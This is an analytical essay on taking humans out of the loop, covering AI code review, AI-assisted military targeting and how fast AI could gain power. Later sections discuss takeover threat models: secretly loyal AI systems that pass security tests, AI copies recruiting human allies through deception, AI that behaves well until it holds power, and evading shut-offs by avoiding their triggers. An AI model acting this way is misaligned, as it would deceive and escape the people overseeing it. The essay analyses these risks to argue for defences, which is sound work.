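At Anthropic, where human review had become a bottleneck, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code before it is merged. When Anthropic tested the idea on old code, it found that the reviewer would have flagged about one in three of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service.

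This is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer, but it doesn't show that one could replace people. All of those bugs had got past Anthropic's checks at the time. The test leaves out the bugs that people had caught, so it can't show how many of those the AI would have missed.

Suppose engineers introduce 100 bugs and human reviewers catch 90. If an AI reviewer working alongside them finds a third of the ten they miss, about seven remain. If the AI worked alone, it might miss only five of the 100, or it might miss 30. Both are compatible with Anthropic's result. To tell them apart, the company could give Claude old changes in which people had found bugs, hide their comments, and count how many of the bugs Claude finds.

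Human review has nevertheless been shrinking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny placed Anthropic on step 3, where automatic checks guard the code and people handle only exceptions. The company was pushing towards step 4, where Claude starts most of the AI agents itself. Anthropic reached step 3 less than two years after releasing Claude Code in February 2025. It makes both the tool and the rules for using it, which probably helped it move so much faster than AT&T.

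One drawback is that staff lose track of their own work. An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, said that he barely looked at raw code any more and that human researchers were losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of research done by models. These remarks don't show how common the problem is, but if it is common, a company that wants to bring back human review may find that its reviewers no longer understand the code well enough to do it.

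### Military targets in the Iran war

The United States used Maven, an AI-supported targeting system made by Palantir, in the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. This reported rate is compatible with both careful checking and almost none, because it doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. If each target took one analyst half an hour to check, 21 analysts on duty at all times could check them all. If a single commander had to approve every strike, they would have had less than a minute and a half for each.

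The causes of the Minab strike are disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings, and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

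If Amodei's description is right, the military kept the step in which a human gives approval, but that doesn't establish how much judgement went into it. Someone who approves a target using an old description of the building can follow every rule and still approve a school as a target. To catch the mistake, that person would need newer information and enough time to look for it. Adding another person at the end of the process would help little if both relied on the same file.

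### Conditions for removing a person

A person is easier to remove from a process safely when someone can easily check the results, people can tolerate the errors that checking misses, and someone with the authority to change the process allows it.

| Process | Can anyone check the result cheaply? | Harm from an error | Who can permit the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connecting a local call | Yes, the caller hears who answers | A wrong number | The telephone company |
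| Trading shares | Partly, with automatic limits on orders and prices | Large losses, some of them reversible | Regulators and exchanges |
| Checking a formal proof | Yes, a computer checks each step | Wasted research | Mathematicians and journals |
| Reviewing code | Partly, with tests and AI reviewers | From a brief fault to a serious security flaw | The company |
| Choosing military targets | Often not before the strike | Deaths | Governments and commanders |

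Permission is the only thing strictly necessary for taking humans out of the loop. Trading firms automated their orders before they had adequate error checks, and regulators added safeguards after the losses. Permission also depends on who would be harmed by a mistake. Knight paid for most of its own error, but the error also moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices and others got better ones. The families in Minab had no say in how the United States chose its targets.

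A company doesn't have to choose between checking everything and checking nothing. If a machine needs *t* hours per case and sends a share *p* of cases to a person who needs *h* hours for each, the average time is

*T* = *t* + *p* × *h*

If an AI writes a code change in one hour and a person takes eight hours to review it, each reviewed change takes nine hours. Reviewing only one change in 20 cuts the average to 1.4 hours, which is 6.4 times faster. Trading halts also bring people in only for some cases. But a machine usually picks those cases, and it may leave out exactly the errors it can't detect, as Knight's systems did.

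### Arguments for and against keeping people

Competition is part of the case for removing human steps. A company that waits a day for each review may lose to one that doesn't, much as slow exchanges lost trades to fast ones. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They warn that companies may skip oversight to save time or money even when they have the staff and tools for it. Automated researchers would also produce more experiments and code for people to review.

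But Chan and colleagues point out that automation could also narrow the gap. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor the agents constantly, which human employees would not accept. Researchers who no longer write code have more time to supervise. AI may also come to make fewer mistakes than people, in which case compulsory human review might add delay and even new errors. The Knight case supports part of this argument, because an automatic limit on orders would have worked far better than staff watching a screen.

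Bodkin and colleagues argue that people have to understand what they approve, because otherwise their approval means nothing. They propose comprehension audits for companies that build the most advanced AI. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and the people responsible would have to explain it without help from AI. They would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the process behind the research, and know the results well. They wouldn't have to explain why the AI model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can fully do that.

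If the team failed the test, it would have to stop developing that work, and any release that depended on it, until it fixed the problem. After repeated failures, it would lose permission to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. As far as Bodkin and colleagues know, no published safety regime makes continued development depend on such a test.

Because auditors would examine only a sample, most work would go ahead without waiting for an audit. Sampling is good at detecting a general decline in understanding. If a team doesn't understand 20% of its work, ten randomly chosen audits have an 89% chance of including at least one piece it doesn't understand, but the chance falls to about 10% if the team doesn't understand 1%. The audits would be a poor way to find a single dangerous change, so a company would still need other checks for that.

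Some evidence suggests that people's understanding of code is already declining. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code had grown while people wrote fewer review comments per line. Accounts that run fleets of agents received far fewer still. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but they may also comment less because the code has fewer problems or an AI reviewer has already pointed them out. An audit would measure understanding more directly.

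In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They expect companies to want this control because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business, but they also want regulation to strengthen the incentive. Knight's loss fits their prediction, since careless automation ruined its finances within an hour. But the incentive is weaker when the damage falls on outsiders or takes years to appear, and a company can't know in advance which of its shortcuts will be expensive.

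AI leaders publicly discussed the question in November 2026. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases it should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about leaving life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued for keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic. The three companies compete, so these statements may also have been marketing.

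Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd" and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He also distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

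Amodei's distinction is reasonable at the extremes, as when a passenger chooses the destination and a machine steers. The distinction is harder to apply to selecting a military target or writing the code of the next AI model, because each is a single task within a larger process that people nominally direct. If AI did every such task and people approved the results without understanding them, people would keep formal authority but have little influence over the outcome.

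## What the limit implies for how fast an AI could gain power

Power here means the ability to get people and institutions to act, or to override them when they refuse. Getting them to act takes votes, appointments, contracts and trust. These depend on how people respond, so an AI does not get them sooner by thinking faster. Overriding people takes fewer willing helpers, and most of the problems with the argument for a cap arise in this case.

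### The case for a cap

Suppose a group with a very capable AI wants to govern a town by legal means and rebuild its power supply. The next election is 400 days away.

| Step | Time | On the critical path? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write a programme | 60 days | No, the group can do it before the election |
| Wait for the election and win it | 400 days | Yes |
| Appoint new officials | 50 days | Yes |
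| Agree contracts with suppliers | 90 days | Yes |

The whole route takes 540 days. If the AI writes the programme in an hour, the group does not take office any sooner. If the AI also does the group's own staff's 30 days of work on the contracts, the route takes 510 days, a speedup of 1.06. The suppliers still need 60 days to read, bargain and decide.

But the group can do far more with the 400 days than its opponents can, such as answering every resident's questions individually. This makes it more likely to win the election, even though the election comes no earlier. The cap therefore limits how soon the group can gain power, but we can infer little from it about how much power the group will gain on election day.

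Anthropic's examples of an election and a friendship come from its most extreme scenario, in which AI systems build their own successors. Even those systems could not find out early what a drug does over decades of use. Anthropic expects most people to experience change at the pace of such bottlenecks, however fast laboratories work. But someone could take control of a country without first changing most people's daily lives. Anthropic also thinks more powerful intelligence might develop new forms of coordination, which could shorten some human steps.

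Narayanan and Kapoor make a fuller case for a cap in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They define power more broadly, as the ability to modify one's environment. They address the worry that more capable AI will gain more power, and that people will then lose control of it. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence mostly hope to make powerful AI share human aims, because they doubt anyone can keep very capable AI from becoming powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor think keeping it from becoming powerful is the more promising approach.

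One argument is that organisations already require a system to perform reliably on less important decisions before it gets to make important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

If an AI had to work for six months at each of five levels of responsibility, it would need two and a half years to reach the top, however fast it could think. But while a person's promotion applies only to that person, an organisation that comes to trust one copy of a model may trust a thousand copies the same day. These trial periods would therefore delay the first copy much more than the rest.

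Trials also reveal little about an AI that behaves well only until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine an AI's internals and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect. If they are right, the delay matters because developers use it for these checks.

*AI as Normal Technology* leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor say needs a deeper analysis. That is a large gap in an argument about power, because armed forces exist partly to override people and already use AI to help choose targets. In a July 2026 talk, Narayanan added that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity in AI progress, for example because AI starts to improve itself. Anthropic's passage about elections and friendships concerns that case, but it is a few sentences long and doesn't consider an AI that ignores the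 constitution.

### A lead over rivals

Power is partly relative, so an actor can gain it while still being slow in absolute terms. In the 100-day example, a firm without AI needs 100 days to finish its flood plan. A rival that uses AI for drafting needs 41.2 days, and one that also automates its review needs 16.7. Working on one plan at a time, the three firms would complete three, eight and 21 plans in a year.

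The value of this lead depends on how the town council chooses. If the council takes the first acceptable plan, the firm with AI drafting beats the rival without AI by almost 59 days. If the council collects plans until day 105 and then decides, both firms wait for the same decision. By that deadline, the firm with AI can draft and review four versions while its rival manages only one, so the firm with AI probably still wins because its plan is better.

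A firm can drop its own review without asking anybody, but the council controls the 15-day approval, and every law-abiding firm has to wait for it. Once two rivals have both automated drafting and review, speeding up those steps further can make neither of them more than about 11% faster. A firm that started building without approval would need only 1.7 days, making it almost ten times as fast as a rival that waited. So the better AI gets, the more an actor stands to gain by ignoring other people's authority, unless someone can stop it.

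How long the lead lasts also matters. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) puts the gap between the most advanced AI and what is publicly available at a few months at most. With a six-month lead, a firm could finish four plans while its rival finished one. A party that had to wait 400 days for an election would lose its lead before the vote.

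An AI lead therefore turns into lasting power mainly when the human steps take less time than the lead lasts. At least two things could make the lead last longer. The leader could use the first few months to stop rivals from catching up, or the leading companies could stop releasing their best models, which would make the gap longer than Kapoor and Narayanan estimate.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

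A ruler who gives an illegal order needs soldiers, officials and technicians to carry it out, and any of them might refuse. In the Forethought paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle. Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI company could build secretly loyal systems, which would pass security tests and act on their loyalty only after an army had deployed them.

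A simple calculation shows how much this could change. Suppose an order requires 100 people, each of them has a 5% chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

If obedient AI systems replace 90 of the 100 people, the chance that the order succeeds rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The order may still take nearly as long as before if the ten remaining people act one after another. Speedup calculations miss the change in the chance of success because they count only how long each step takes, and a person who could refuse affects that chance even if approving takes no time.

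Real people do not decide independently. One refusal may encourage others, or nearly everyone may obey because they expect everyone else to. A ruler can also dismiss those who refuse and look for replacements, although each search takes time and gives more people a warning.

Most of the human steps that remain in this route come early. Someone has to approve the budget for the AI systems, test them and give them access to weapons or records. The coup can't happen until these steps are done, and they could take years. But the people who take them may not intend to help a coup. A ministry might replace its clerks because AI is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. By the time a ruler gives the illegal order, the slow steps have already been completed, and few people saw a reason to object to them.

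Machines also need electricity, spare parts and repairs. As long as people provide these, those people can strike. Machines that are already running would not stop at once, so a strike might come too late to prevent a takeover, but it could still make the takeover hard to sustain. A ruler who wanted a working economy would depend on people for longer, until machines could do most of the work people do.

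Replacing people with AI doesn't have to remove every refusal, since developers can build AI to refuse some orders too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures would have to be in place before AI took over people's posts, because afterwards the ruler might control the auditors.

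### Many copies recruiting many people

A human step that takes two months for one person still takes two months when a thousand people each do it at the same time. Holden Karnofsky relies partly on this kind of scale in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems with roughly human abilities coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could succeed.

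Training such an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The estimate rests on a forecast for a system developed around 2036, so the exact number is unreliable, but the argument depends only on the number being very large.

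People could still shut down the computers, so the copies would need property and servers of their own. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could rent these for them. The copies might recruit allies through deception, threats, or honest promises of better treatment once AI is in charge.

Suppose each attempt to win someone over takes 60 days and one in 50 succeeds. A single copy that approaches one person at a time would need an average of 3,000 days, or about eight years, to find an ally. If 5,000 copies each approached a different person, they would have about 100 allies after 60 days, but adding more copies would not shorten those 60 days.

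Recruiting in parallel makes the plan harder to hide. If one in every 1,000 people reports the approach, a copy that makes 50 approaches has a 95% chance of going unreported. With 5,000 approaches, the chance is below 1%. The copies could lower this risk by hiding what they are, since someone who rents servers to what looks like an ordinary company has nothing to report.

Having many copies helps much less when the plan needs one particular person. Five thousand copies cannot all befriend the same defence minister, whose attention is limited, like that of the busy reviewer in the queueing example. If a copy must befriend an aide to meet an adviser, and then befriend the adviser to meet the minister, three relationships of 60 days each take 180 days.

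Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If so, the one-in-50 success rate might stay low. Their prediction is a weaker reply to Karnofsky than to someone who expects superhuman persuasion, because the copies can make up for a low rate by approaching more people. Also, someone who rents out a building for good money may not be acting against their own interests.

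Others object that if many companies and governments have AI, no single actor can defeat the rest. Karnofsky replies that this wouldn't help if the AI systems on all sides had goals that differed from people's and were willing to work together. His argument assumes they would be willing, which is doubtful for systems from rival developers. But if they did negotiate, no human step would slow them down.

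### Breaking one link

The economists' weak-link argument partly goes back to the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts how the shuttle exploded because its rubber seals became brittle in record cold and leaked. The disaster partly inspired Michael Kremer's O-ring model of economic development, named after the seals. If every part is essential, damaging a single one can do great harm.

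For this reason, Jones argues, weak links may speed up AI's risks while slowing its benefits. Someone with an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could do great harm by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Opening a bank, for example, takes software, staff, official permission and customers who trust it with their savings, so an AI that writes software a hundred times faster brings the opening day only slightly closer. But someone who wants to stop an existing bank's payments may need only one flaw in its software. The attacker can therefore rely on the AI's strongest ability, while the founders are held back by its weakest relevant one. The attacker can also choose which bank to target. If each of 100 banks has an independent 1% chance of a flaw that the AI can exploit, there is about a 63% chance that at least one does.

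The number of possible attackers matters too. In slides from February 2026, Jones notes that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are rare. If one person in a million would use a dangerous AI to cause a disaster, an AI with ten users is probably safe, but one with ten million users has about ten who would try.

An attack on software requires hardly any human steps from the attacker, but human steps still limit how fast defenders can respond. Defenders have to notice the attack, decide whether to disconnect the system, and then repair it. So human slowness, which protects people in the other cases, helps the attacker here.

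Kapoor and Narayanan point out that biological attacks also require materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. Attackers still have to obtain these, which limits how fast they can act, and defenders can add further steps, for instance by screening orders for synthetic biology products. An attacker who hacked a virology laboratory, as in Jones's example, might avoid some of these steps because the dangerous material is already there.

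Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the best-known advocates of the view that AI's effects will be slow, also limit that argument to jobs and the economy. An attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything, so for misuse they rely instead on the balance between attack and defence. Automated tools that find flaws far better than any unaided person have been freely available for years, and defenders gained from them because they had better access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that when the internet was new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk during the transition to AI.

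But an attack can do harm without giving the attacker power. Stopping a country's payments, for example, doesn't by itself make anyone obey. To gain power that way, the attacker has to threaten another attack, and people have to believe the threat and give in, which can take hours or weeks. Disabling opponents is more direct because it doesn't require anyone's agreement. An attacker who cut off communication between the courts and the police would gain power relative to both.

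An AI could also steal trust instead of earning it. With access to a minister's account, it could send orders that officials would follow because of trust the minister had built over years. The orders would work until somebody phoned the minister to check them. To keep power for longer, the AI would need something else, such as machines that obey it or many frightened people.

A second, independent payment system would reduce the damage. If an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking each one, the chance of breaking both is 1%. But if both run the same software, a single flaw may let the attacker break both.

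### Preparation that nobody notices

Even if every human step takes as long as it does today, the delay protects people only if they recognise what is happening and act in time. In one of Karnofsky's scenarios, AI systems mostly behave well and wait while companies buy more of them and give them more responsibility. These human steps may take years, and all of them lie on the critical path to a takeover, but companies take them willingly because they are profitable.

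Karnofsky compares this to a revolution. Most people who want to overthrow a government avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail, then join in quickly once they see a chance of winning. He expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough for people to prevent a takeover.

What matters is how much time remains after others recognise the aim. If the whole route takes *T* days, others recognise it on day *d*, and they need *r* days to stop it, they succeed only if

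*T* − *d* > *r*

Suppose the route takes 730 days and a parliament needs 90 days to pass a law and enforce it. If its members recognise the danger on day 600, they have 40 days to spare. If they recognise it on day 700, they are 60 days too late, even though the human steps delayed the takeover by almost two years. Another year of unnoticed preparation would give them more chances to spot the danger, but no more time to respond once they had.

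The defenders' response also depends on human steps. Ministers have to agree, courts have to hear the case, and governments may have to negotiate with one another. AI can help detect the danger and draft a law, but people still have to vote on it. If an attacker has removed most of the human steps on its own side, the limit may slow only the defenders.

Defenders can take some of these steps in advance. If a parliament has already decided under what conditions an operator must disconnect an AI system, *r* might fall from 90 days to a few minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such automatic shut-offs, which work like the trading halts introduced after the flash crash. But a shut-off responds only to the signs its designers thought of, so an AI that understood them might be able to avoid triggering it.

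### Making use of the delay

Jones expects that growth could explode "but slowly", and wants people to use the intervening years to prepare. A summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, published by Princeton (2026), puts the delay at 75 years and suggests that humanity may have time to deal with inequality, political problems and the existential risks of AI.

The 75 years come from Jones and Tonetti's model of the whole economy. Breaking into a payment system or replacing a ruler's staff requires AI to be good at far fewer tasks than an economic explosion does. The model does not estimate when either becomes possible. The time to prepare for these risks could be much shorter than 75 years, and part of it may already have passed.

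Jones also estimates how much preparation would be worth paying for. US policy analysts often value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, the calculation supports spending about 5% of GDP every year, even if people place no value on future generations.

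As Jones notes, this ignores how well the spending would work. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, it would be worth spending about 0.5% of GDP a year. Jones thinks a third of 1%, or about $100 billion, is easy to justify. AI companies have too little reason to spend this much because they do not bear all the risk they create. Jones raises a tax on AI chips as one way to pay for safety work.

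Kapoor and Narayanan would use the time to make society more resilient. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report flaws, and better tracking of dangerous materials. Hospitals and grid operators can do much of this in parallel. But they need money and information first, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. Building resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide funding, and many agencies to cooperate. The president could restrict AI companies in far fewer steps, which helps explain why restrictions look tempting.

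They oppose relying on such restrictions, partly because a single technical breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could make them ineffective. They also think restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only a few months. That delay could still be valuable if hospitals used it to repair their systems.

Anthropic would like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI. Slowing or pausing would lengthen the delay. A pause would require leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped too. Verification would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. If only the more cautious companies stopped, the least cautious could catch up, which might leave everyone less safe.

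An agreement to pause would also depend on human steps that take time. Governments and companies would have to decide what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes, and then build ways to check on one another. Countries took decades to develop the methods and trust that earlier arms control agreements needed. If negotiators wait until an AI is clearly gaining power, they probably won't have time to finish these steps.
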